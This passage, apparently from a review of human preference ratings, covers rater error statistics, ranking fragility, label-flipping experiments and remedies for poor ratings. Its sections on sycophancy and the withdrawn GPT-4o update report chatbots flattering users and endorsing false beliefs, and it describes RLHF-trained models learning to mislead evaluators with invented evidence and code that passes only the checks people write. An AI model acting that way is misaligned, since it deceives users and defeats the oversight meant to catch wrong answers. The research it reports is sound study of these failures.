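The improvement depends on raters making mistakes independently. Suppose that one pair in ten contains a false claim that fools every rater, and that each rater independently gets 11% of the other pairs wrong, so the overall error rate per rater is still 0.2. A majority of three would then be wrong on 13% of pairs, and a majority of 100 would still be wrong on 10%. Two raters would agree on 82% of pairs, and a researcher who put that figure into the agreement formula would estimate an error rate of about 0.10, half the true rate.

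A majority vote also doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompts. A win rate is meant to compare two models on everything users might ask, but a study uses only a sample of prompts. If one model is good at recipes and the sample happens to include many cooking prompts, that model's win rate will be higher. Two more ratings of a recipe make it clearer which recipe is better, but they don't show which model writes better cover letters.

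If r is the correlation between two raters' votes on the same pair, then k ratings of that pair are worth:

Independent ratings = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the running example, with w at 60% and e at 0.2, two raters both vote for model A on 40% of pairs. If their votes were unrelated, both would vote for A on 31% (0.56²). The correlation between their votes is (0.40 − 0.56²) ÷ (0.56 × 0.44), or 0.35. Three ratings of one pair therefore provide about as much information as 1.8 ratings of separate pairs, and even unlimited ratings of one pair provide only as much as 2.9.

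To detect model A's lead, a researcher could collect one rating on each of 540 prompts or three ratings on each of about 310, for a total of about 930 ratings. New prompts are a better use of money than repeat ratings unless the prompts are expensive to write, as they might be in medicine or law.

Treating repeated ratings as separate comparisons also makes a result look more precise than it is. With 100 prompts and three raters per prompt, a researcher who treats the 300 ratings as independent would report a margin of error of 5.6 points, when it should be 7.3.

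### Guanaco and its 80 prompts

A well-known paper from 2023 shows how much this matters. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, introduced a way to train large models on a single graphics processor and used it to make a family of chatbots called Guanaco. They compared Guanaco with other chatbots on 80 prompts, with three Mechanical Turk workers judging each pair of answers. GPT-4 also judged the answers to the same prompts. The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters:

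| Model | Workers' Elo score | Workers' rank | GPT-4's Elo score | GPT-4's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1 | 1348 | 1 |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 | 2 | 1022 | 2 |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 | 3 | 879 | 8 |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 | 4 | 992 | 3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 | 5 | 974 | 4 |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 | 6 | 913 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 916 | 7 | 966 | 5 |
| Bard | 909 | 8 | 902 | 7 |

The workers placed the smallest Guanaco third, above a version nearly twice its size with the same training data. GPT-4 placed it last.

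The workers' Fleiss's kappa was 0.42. When raters have two options, kappa is close to the correlation between two votes on the same pair. Three ratings therefore count as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.42), or about 1.6 independent ones, and 80 prompts give about 130 independent comparisons for each pair of models. The win rate's margin of error is 8.6 percentage points, or about 60 Elo points between two closely matched models.

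The Elo scores are somewhat more precise than that because they also draw on each model's results against the others. If workers compared every pair of models and each comparison used fresh prompts, the margin would be about 30 points. But all the comparisons used the same 80 prompts, so the margin is probably between 30 and 60 points. Ties would narrow it a little.

Guanaco-7B leads Guanaco-13B by 35 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 55%. That lead is too small to show that the smaller model was better. The abstract's claim that Guanaco outperformed all previous openly released models on these prompts has the same weakness, because Guanaco-65B led Vicuna-13B by only 39 points in the workers' ratings. The claim rests mainly on scores out of ten from GPT-4, which gave Guanaco-65B 99.3% of ChatGPT's score and an older open model, Open Assistant, 94.9%. Each figure has a margin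 of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so these scores don't establish the claim either.

The data better support the claim that people preferred Guanaco-65B to ChatGPT. Guanaco-65B led by 107 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 65% and is well outside the margin of error. However, the lead may be specific to these 80 prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, Guanaco-65B led ChatGPT by 56 points on the 80 prompts but trailed it by seven on a larger set of 953 prompts.

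Dettmers and colleagues put Guanaco-65B's chance of beating GPT-4 at 30%. The workers' ratings clearly show that GPT-4 was better, but with 130 independent comparisons, Guanaco's chance could be anywhere from about 22% to 38%.

The abstract describes GPT-4's judgments as a cheap and reasonable alternative to human ones. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.55 between the two rankings, but with only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. Nearly all the disagreement concerns Guanaco-7B. Without it, the two rankings would differ only in the order of ChatGPT and Guanaco-13B. Because one model affects the result this much, eight models provide very weak evidence for or against using GPT-4 in place of human raters.

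The workers and GPT-4 judged answers to the same 80 prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain why they disagreed about Guanaco-7B. Careless clicking could have hidden a real gap between Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-65B, but it is unlikely to have put Guanaco-7B 94 points ahead of ChatGPT. Perhaps the workers liked a style that all the Guanaco models had learned from the same training data.

Dettmers and colleagues report Elo scores based on GPT-4's judgments with a margin of error of one point. They calculated that margin by shuffling the same matches into 10,000 different orders, so it reflects only the effect of match order, which is small. The eight-point gap between Vicuna-13B (974) and ChatGPT (966) exceeds this margin, but it corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%, which would take nearly 15,000 independent comparisons to detect.

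More raters per pair would have made only slightly smaller leads detectable. With 80 prompts and three raters per pair, the smallest true lead that a direct comparison of two models would detect 80% of the time corresponds to an observed win rate of about 62%. With unlimited raters, that win rate would be 60%.

### Why small studies exaggerate

Eighty prompts was a normal size for a human evaluation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 41 papers from a leading 2019 language-technology conference in which people scored machine-written text. Of the experiments, 69% used 100 texts or fewer, and most collected three ratings per text. A third didn't report how many ratings they collected.

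Card and colleagues then simulated such experiments. In their simulations, some texts were better than others and some raters were stricter, with the amount of variation taken from several large datasets. With typical variation, three workers and 100 texts gave adequate power only if one system was better by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a very large improvement. Even with unusually low variation, detecting an advantage of 0.2 points on a five-point scale took at least ten ratings of each text.

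These simulations concern scores rather than choices between two answers, but small studies of win rates have the same problem. If the true win rate is 56%, a study of 100 independent comparisons has only about a one-in-five chance of finding a significant difference. Among the studies that do find one, the average win rate will be about 63%, because with 100 comparisons nothing below about 60% is significant. If researchers mostly publish significant results, most published win rates from studies like these will be too high.

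Readers often can't check for this. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which only 23% of papers on text generation reported a statistical analysis of their results. In the 2023 dialogue study, the modified chatbot's win rate was 56% over 200 pairs, with ties counted as half a win. The 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 62%, so the modified chatbot may have been clearly better or hardly better at all.

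Under Lee's simple rule, the number of comparisons a study needs for 90% power is 2.63 divided by the square of the expected lead over 50%. For a win rate of 56%, that is 2.63 ÷ 0.06², or 731 comparisons. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Arena, the median pair had a win rate of 82%, which only 26 votes would have been enough to detect. But six of the 34 pairs had win rates within ten points of 50%, and these typically needed about 500 votes.

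Lee suggests estimating the expected lead from a pilot study of 30 to 100 votes, but this is risky for close contests. A pilot of 50 votes with a result of 56% has a margin of error of 14 points, so the true win rate could be as high as 70%, which takes 66 votes to detect, or it could be below 50%. It would be safer to decide on the smallest worthwhile lead in advance and plan for enough votes to detect it.

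Lee also argues, on weak evidence, that differences between models are easier to detect with MT-Bench's fixed questions than with Arena's open-ended ones, because preferences vary about a third less between MT-Bench questions than between Arena prompts. The median lead was smaller on MT-Bench than on Arena (28.5 points compared with 32.1). And because few Arena prompts have more than one vote, the calculation can't separate differences between prompts from disagreement between raters, and probably counts both as differences between prompts.

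### More prompts or more raters

In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. They used datasets in which several people had labelled each item to simulate a large supply of human labels and two models. The first model gave each label as often as people did, and the second did the same with random noise added. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings at which a statistical test could detect that the first model was better.

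The answer depended on how they scored the models. One measure, accuracy, checks whether a model's most common label for an item matches the most common human label. Another, total variation, compares the full spread of labels, so a model that captures a 60–40 split between "toxic" and "not toxic" scores better than one that always gives the majority's answer. The table shows the smallest sufficient number of ratings and the number of raters per item that worked best with it:

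| Material | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness of short texts | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

When the metric was accuracy, it was usually best to use almost all the ratings on new items, although 100 raters per item worked best on one set of tweets about jobs, which had 12 possible labels. When the metric was total variation, large groups of raters per item worked better. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more repeatable results than fewer. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* contrasts these numbers with the one to five raters per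 item that most researchers use.

Pandita and colleagues conclude that adding raters is often more effective than adding items. This holds for measures of the full spread of opinion. But the best designs in the table would be risky to copy, because a study with 1,000 ratings and 120 raters per item would cover only eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because the noise affects every comment in the same way. A real model might be accurate on insults and inaccurate on sarcasm, and eight comments could easily include no sarcasm. Pandita and colleagues say they couldn't afford to test their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

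Their data consists of comments, conversations and tweets that people labelled for toxicity, safety, offensiveness or information about jobs, not choices between two chatbot answers. A win rate is an average of votes over many prompts, so one rater per prompt is the most efficient design, as it mostly was for accuracy. But a developer who wants to know how many people would object to a particular answer needs a large group to read it. A study with only one rating per pair can't measure agreement, so researchers who want to estimate the error rate have to repeat at least some ratings.

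### Two votes out of 57,477

Removing very few votes can change which model ranks first, even in a ranking based on tens of thousands of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would have this effect. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough. On MT-Bench, it took 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%.

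The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, because trying every combination of votes would take far too long. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to confirm that it changed. The most influential votes are those with surprising results. If a model's score gives it a 90% chance of beating an opponent, losing to that opponent counts against it nearly twice as much as losing to an equally rated model.

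In both of the decisive Arena votes, GPT-4-0125-preview surprisingly lost to a small model. It lost to Vicuna-13B on a question about Python and to the 45th-ranked model on a request for C++ projects. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it predicted that most users would have preferred GPT-4's in both cases. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that perhaps the voters "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention".

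The paper gives conflicting accounts of which model ranked first before the change. But removing a model's losses raises its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved up from second place, overtaking GPT-4-1106-preview.

Two nearly equal models should swap places easily. If one candidate wins an election by a single vote, removing two of the winner's votes reverses the result, even if every voter chose carefully. The change also looks stranger than it is when compared with the total of 57,477 votes, because those votes cover dozens of models and most of them involve neither of the top two.

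Huang and colleagues' own tests support this reply. They ran 100 trials, each removing a random 1% of the Arena votes, and the leader stayed first in 77 of them. Removing 1% at random typically shifts the gap between two scores by about a tenth of the gap's standard error (the usual size of its chance variation). If such a small shift changed the leader in 23% of trials, the gap was only about 7% of a standard error. The two versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied, and listing either one first would have been reasonable.

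A bigger gap also made the ranking more stable. When the researchers left out the second-placed model, it took 38 votes to change the leader, and when they left out the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. Rankings can be fragile even without rater error. In a ranking of NBA teams, where the winner of each game is known, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

The reply is weaker against a ranking that already allows for chance. Arena has also published ranks that treat models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, and Huang and colleagues still changed the group in first place by removing 29 votes. But two intervals may overlap only slightly, and a few votes will then decide whether the models count as tied. The researchers also removed the most damaging votes they could find, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary mistakes would change the ranking.

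Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its expert raters and carefully written questions. The comparison can't establish that, because MT-Bench had only six models and the gap between its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may have been wider. Expert raters also can't be the whole explanation, because changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes (1.7%) when a language model judged the answers instead of people.

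## Experiments on training models with flawed preference labels

Developers also train chatbots on preference judgments, so raters' mistakes can change what a chatbot writes as well as where it ranks. To measure the effect, researchers train models on deliberately reversed labels. A moderate share of random errors does fairly little harm. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer do more, because the chatbot learns to produce what the raters wrongly favoured.

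### How one label changes a model

Training takes the reward model's score for the answer a rater chose, subtracts its score for the answer they rejected, and turns the gap, d, into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula:

Predicted probability of the rater's choice = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d))

Here exp(−d) means 2.718 to the power of −d. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability. Each label pushes d upwards with a strength of one minus the predicted probability. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this training as the usual first stage of RLHF.

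Suppose the reward model scores the better answer two points above the worse one, so it predicts that people will choose the better answer 88% of the time. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals the difference between the label and this prediction. A correct label therefore widens the gap with a gradient of 0.12, while a label that favors the worse answer narrows it with a gradient of 0.88, about seven times as large.

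When a model gives the better answer an 88% chance of being preferred but a fifth of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the wrong labels push the two scores together more strongly than the correct labels push them apart (0.2 × 0.88 is more than 0.8 × 0.12), so the gap shrinks. The two effects balance when the predicted probability is 80%, a gap of 1.4 points. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, confirmed this in a small simulation with a single pair of answers. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the better answer still scores higher, so random error weakens the training signal without reversing it. Real datasets usually have only one label per pair, though, so errors cancel out only across similar pairs, and a large model can memorise some of the wrong labels.

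In the second stage of RLHF, when the chatbot learns to write high-scoring answers, a penalty stops it from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and applies the same loss to the chatbot itself. An answer's score is then:

Score = β × log(probability of writing the answer now ÷ probability before training)

The constant β controls how far the chatbot can move away from the model it started as. With DPO, a wrong label directly makes the chatbot more likely to write the worse answer relative to the better one. DPO also takes less computation than RLHF, and most of the label-flipping experiments use DPO.

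### Flipping a known share of labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's preferences as correct so that they would know which labels were wrong. A smaller language model wrote pairs of Reddit summaries and pairs of replies to Anthropic's prompts. The reward model labelled each pair, and the researchers reversed a chosen share of the labels. They then trained the small model with DPO and used the same reward model to judge how often its outputs beat those it produced before DPO.

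When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, each additional ten points of errors lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong and hurt only at 50%, when the labels carried no information.

Gao and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of the labels in real preference data are wrong, and later papers repeat the figure. It is probably too high for human raters. The human part of the estimate comes from MT-Bench and matches how often two raters there disagreed, which was 19% with ties left out and 37% with ties counted. Disagreement overstates error because two raters can disagree when only one is mistaken, or when neither is. The agreement rates found in repeat ratings imply error rates of about 11% to 28%, and error rates in that range did modest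 damage in this experiment.

### Finding doubtful labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for wrong labels in Anthropic's data. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's and averaged the results across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even after training on the opposite label. In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study for a test, and the worker preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice.

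The researchers compared the labels in a separate validation set with GPT-4's choices. The two matched for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps. A reward model trained only on the most doubtful fifth of the data did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels improved it. In GPT-4's evaluations of the resulting chatbots, cleaning the data clearly improved their replies to harmful requests but made less difference to their helpfulness.

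This shows that the method finds labels that most other labels contradict, which aren't necessarily mistakes. If most workers like long answers, the ten models will learn to score long answers highly, and a careful worker's vote for a short, correct answer will look wrong. GPT-4 may share the preference, so its agreement doesn't show that the vote was a mistake. Reward models trained on the original labels were better at predicting the original human choices in the validation set. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to fitting the noise, but some of that noise could be real preferences that the cleaning removed.

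*RLTHF* (2025) reversed labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, which amounted to 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. This raised the DPO-trained model's win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on Anthropic's data, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, also had to judge each method by the model it produced, because nobody knows which labels in the original data are correct.

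### Training that discounts surprising labels

Instead of changing the labels, researchers can change the loss so that a wrong label does less damage. Wang, Liu and colleagues use:

Loss = −log[(exp(d) + a) ÷ (exp(d) + 1)]

Here a is the assumed error rate divided by one minus that rate, so an error rate of 20% gives 0.25. In the earlier example with a two-point gap, this reduces the push from a wrong label from 0.88 to 0.23, but the push from a correct label only from 0.12 to 0.09. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the correct ones now outweigh the wrong ones, and the gap keeps widening.

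The researchers tested the loss on human preference data, with up to 40% of the labels reversed at random. GPT-5 compared each trained model with its starting version. These are the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model:

| Data and training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Dialogue, new loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
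| Summaries, DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Summaries, new loss | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

The added flips were made to labels that already included mistakes. If a fifth of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave 44% wrong, so the new loss did well on very poor data. It also helped when no labels were flipped, which Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute to mistakes in the original labels. That explanation is plausible, but a different loss can improve training for other reasons, so the gain doesn't measure how many labels were wrong.

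Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a weight that falls if the model strongly contradicts the label, and can fall far enough to reverse it. Their model, trained with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, had a higher win rate than one trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. Undoing the flips could at best have restored the original data, so it can't explain all of the advantage.

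They also prove a limit on what any such method can do with one label per pair. Suppose a researcher knows exactly how strongly people favour one answer, expressed as a score gap d, and a particular label is equally likely to have been reversed or not. The researcher's best guess about whether it was reversed will be wrong with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(|d|)), which is 12% for a gap of two points and 38% for a gap of half a point. When two answers are close, a rater may reasonably prefer either, so a single label can't reveal a mistake.

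Other 2026 experiments used safety data. In *CompassDPO* (2026), all the methods got worse as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 30%, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) got its best results, at flip rates up to 40%, by adding scores from an outside reward model not trained on the flipped labels. This partly amounts to using better labels, and it works only if the outside model is free of the same errors.

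### Do random flips resemble real mistakes?

Randomly flipping labels imitates a rater who occasionally clicks the wrong button. Most real mistakes depend on the answers being compared, and they are probably more common when the two answers are close in quality, as OpenAI's summary comparisons suggest. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the chance of a flip depend on features of the pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) and *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026) concentrate simulated errors on close pairs. In the latter, a study of image labelling, people disagreed with the known answer on 16% of hard pairs.

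Gao and colleagues also compared uniform flips with two kinds of error that mostly affect close pairs, and found no significant difference in harm at the same error rate. Dropping the closest pairs, which removed over half the data, improved training when the errors were concentrated in those pairs but didn't help against uniform flips. Their filter relied on the same reward model that had defined the correct labels, so a developer without such a model should expect a smaller benefit.

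The main shortcoming of these simulated errors is that none consistently favours one kind of answer. Suppose raters choose the longer answer without reading in 30% of pairs and judge the rest perfectly, and the longer answer is better half the time. Only 15% of the labels are wrong, a rate at which random flips do little harm. But the raters choose the better answer every time it is longer and only 70% of the time when it is shorter. A reward model can predict these labels more accurately by adding points for length, and the chatbot can then raise its score by writing more.

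More data of the same kind would teach the reward model this bonus more precisely. Labels that raters copied from a chatbot would do similar damage.

### Raters who prefer agreeable falsehoods

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether preference data encourages it. Using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They estimated how each feature affected the workers' choices.

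Agreement with the user was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer workers preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Workers also favoured truthful answers. Training on this data therefore rewards both agreement and truthfulness, which conflict when the user is wrong.

To test that conflict directly, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher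 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers without internet access also judged each pair of agreeable and explained answers. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had not stated the false beliefs themselves, so a user who held one might be more likely to prefer the agreeable answer.

The researchers deliberately made the test severe by using a reward model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 attempts at each agreeable answer. The 95% also partly reflects a reasonable preference for answers that explain something. The "hardest" misconceptions were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so its reward model was bound to do poorly on them. The experiment shows that raters and reward models can prefer a well-written falsehood, but not how often such falsehoods appear in ordinary data.

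Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 became more likely to tailor feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat users' mistakes during reinforcement learning. But it was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, and using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) later tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Models fresh from pretraining rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected. Every version with further training did so more often, including those trained to imitate example answers but not yet trained on preferences. Preference labels may strengthen this tendency, but they can't be its only source.

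### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A chatbot trained on the judgments of people who can't check its answers might learn to be persuasive instead of correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-option question about a long text and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators from Upwork had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

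The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and with one based on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests. RLHF hardly improved correctness in any of the three experiments, but evaluators approved more answers:

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
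|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

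In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then reported serious problems in the code. The training software cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate, and the reward models didn't receive the text at all. Because the model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, the model could learn little except persuasion.

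When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model, training with the Arena-based reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the improved model's remaining mistakes may have become more convincing.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that such cuts are common in training software, and that they withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read it. This is too extreme a model of ordinary raters, because even someone with three minutes can search a text for a quotation, and the reward model had no text to search. The question-answering results show what a model learns when its reward contains almost no information about whether its answers are true, and they probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary RLHF.

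The programming result is stronger. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and included changes to memory and newer training data. In its first notice, which a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

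A ChatGPT user judges one answer in their own conversation, and only if they feel like it, whereas a crowdworker follows instructions to compare two answers. The user is also the person being flattered. The case is therefore weak evidence about paid ratings, but it shows that a developer can train a widely used product on user approval and get a result it doesn't want.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the thumbs data caused the problem. The company's "early assessment" is that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. To isolate the data's effect, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical versions with and without it, and it reports no such test.

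It explains more clearly why OpenAI missed the fault. The company's standard tests looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results.

### When evaluators share the training raters' bias

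If a chatbot learns to exploit a weakness in its raters, other raters with the same weakness will mistake the fault for an improvement. Suppose a new version is no better than the old one but has learned to write longer answers. If raters automatically choose the longer answer in 15% of comparisons, as in the earlier calculation, the new version will win 57.5% of comparisons, and new raters with the same habit will produce the same result.

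Wen and colleagues based the training reward in their programming experiment on two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three per program. This reward predicted human verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as one person's verdict predicted another's (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49). After training, the model could write incorrect programs that passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, though it usually failed the evaluator's first test.

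Label-flipping experiments can't detect a bias that the labels share with the judge. Gao and colleagues used one reward model both to define the right labels and to judge the trained chatbot. Random flips lowered the win rate because the flipped labels disagreed with the reward model's scores. But if the reward model had given long answers higher scores just for being long, a chatbot that learned to write them would have scored well.

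Wen and colleagues point out that developers who read a sample of answers themselves may also miss the fault, because the same arguments can persuade them. OpenAI's expert testers had an advantage over the users in its trial, because their job was to judge the model both by how it felt to use and against the company's written rules for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

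## Trials of ways to get better ratings

Most remedies for bad ratings address one fault. Screening and attention checks reduce careless rating, separate questions make vague instructions clearer, and specialists or search tools supply missing knowledge. None of these remedies removes differences in taste. Researchers usually judge a remedy by whether raters agree more afterwards, but raters can agree more and still be wrong, so the most useful trials also compare ratings with known answers.

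### Screening workers before they start

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could reliably evaluate article summaries. They admitted only US workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rating of at least 99%, and put 200 of them through two stages of screening.

In the first stage, workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities, such as whether everything in a summary also appears in the article. They then judged three summaries, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own. As an attention check, the researchers also instructed workers to ignore the task and select particular answers, and 62 workers failed to do so. Only 26 workers (13%) passed the check and made at most one mistake.

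The second stage tested workers' stamina by having them score summaries from 1 to 10 for about an hour. Twelve workers finished, or 6% of those who started. The whole search cost $514, about $43 for each worker found.

The researchers then gave these twelve a new task, comparing the information in pairs of summaries, and eight completed it. They gave the same task to 276 workers who hadn't gone through the screening and to eight from CloudResearch's approved list. They also compared scores with experts' on 50 questions:

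| Raters | Agreement (alpha) | Correlation with experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unscreened workers | 0.080 | Not given |
| Unscreened workers, filtered afterwards | 0.380 to 0.754 | 0.10 (−0.56 to 0.69) |
| Screened workers | 0.534 | 0.03 (−0.61 to 0.65) |
| CloudResearch workers | 0.513 | 0.08 (−0.58 to 0.67) |
| GPT-4 | Not given | 0.83 (0.41 to 0.96) |

Screening greatly increased agreement, but the trial can't show whether it increased accuracy, because the intervals for the workers are too wide. They range from a fairly close match with the experts to a strong tendency to contradict them. The test had 50 questions, but the intervals are about as wide as ten independent items would produce.

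In the second row, the researchers used a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence, largely from how well they agree with others, and dropped those with low scores. Filtering this way easily inflates agreement because it keeps people who agree. The strictest cut-off produced the highest alpha in the table, but it left ratings for only 18 of the 30 tasks, with an average of 1.2 workers on each.

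NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has a milder form of the same problem. NVIDIA collected up to five ratings for disputed answers and kept the three closest together, which makes the raters appear to agree more than they did. If the raters had been choosing between two options, at least three of any five votes would have matched, so even random votes would have appeared to agree perfectly.

One worker passed both of Zhang and Mille's stages but submitted most of the second-stage tasks in less time than the researchers thought necessary to read the article. Removing this worker raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. Researchers need checks during the job as well as an entrance test, because a worker who is able to do the work may not keep doing it.

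### What attention checks catch and miss

In *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026), Mechanical Turk workers compared answers to questions about long videos, with one trivial check in every ten items. The workers passed all 40 checks, so the checks couldn't separate careful raters from careless ones, though the workers may all have been careful.

An annotator can also pass the checks and still give unusual ratings. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German comments on TikTok, one annotator passed but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers excluded this person, who may have misunderstood the question or sincerely held a minority view. Excluding them would raise agreement in either case.

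Attention checks are weak protection against raters who use AI. Only 24% of the workers in *Real-World Summarization* passed the attention check, but the language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed it. A worker who pasted everything into a chatbot could therefore seem more attentive than most workers.

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) combined several defences. It included three checks in every 30 posts and excluded anyone who failed two. It also prohibited AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged workers who selected and copied text. The paper acknowledges that no protocol can fully prevent AI use. Velutharambath and colleagues likewise say that measures such as disabling copy and paste or showing prompts as images reduce AI-assisted responses but don't eliminate them. A flag for copying would also miss someone who photographs the screen.

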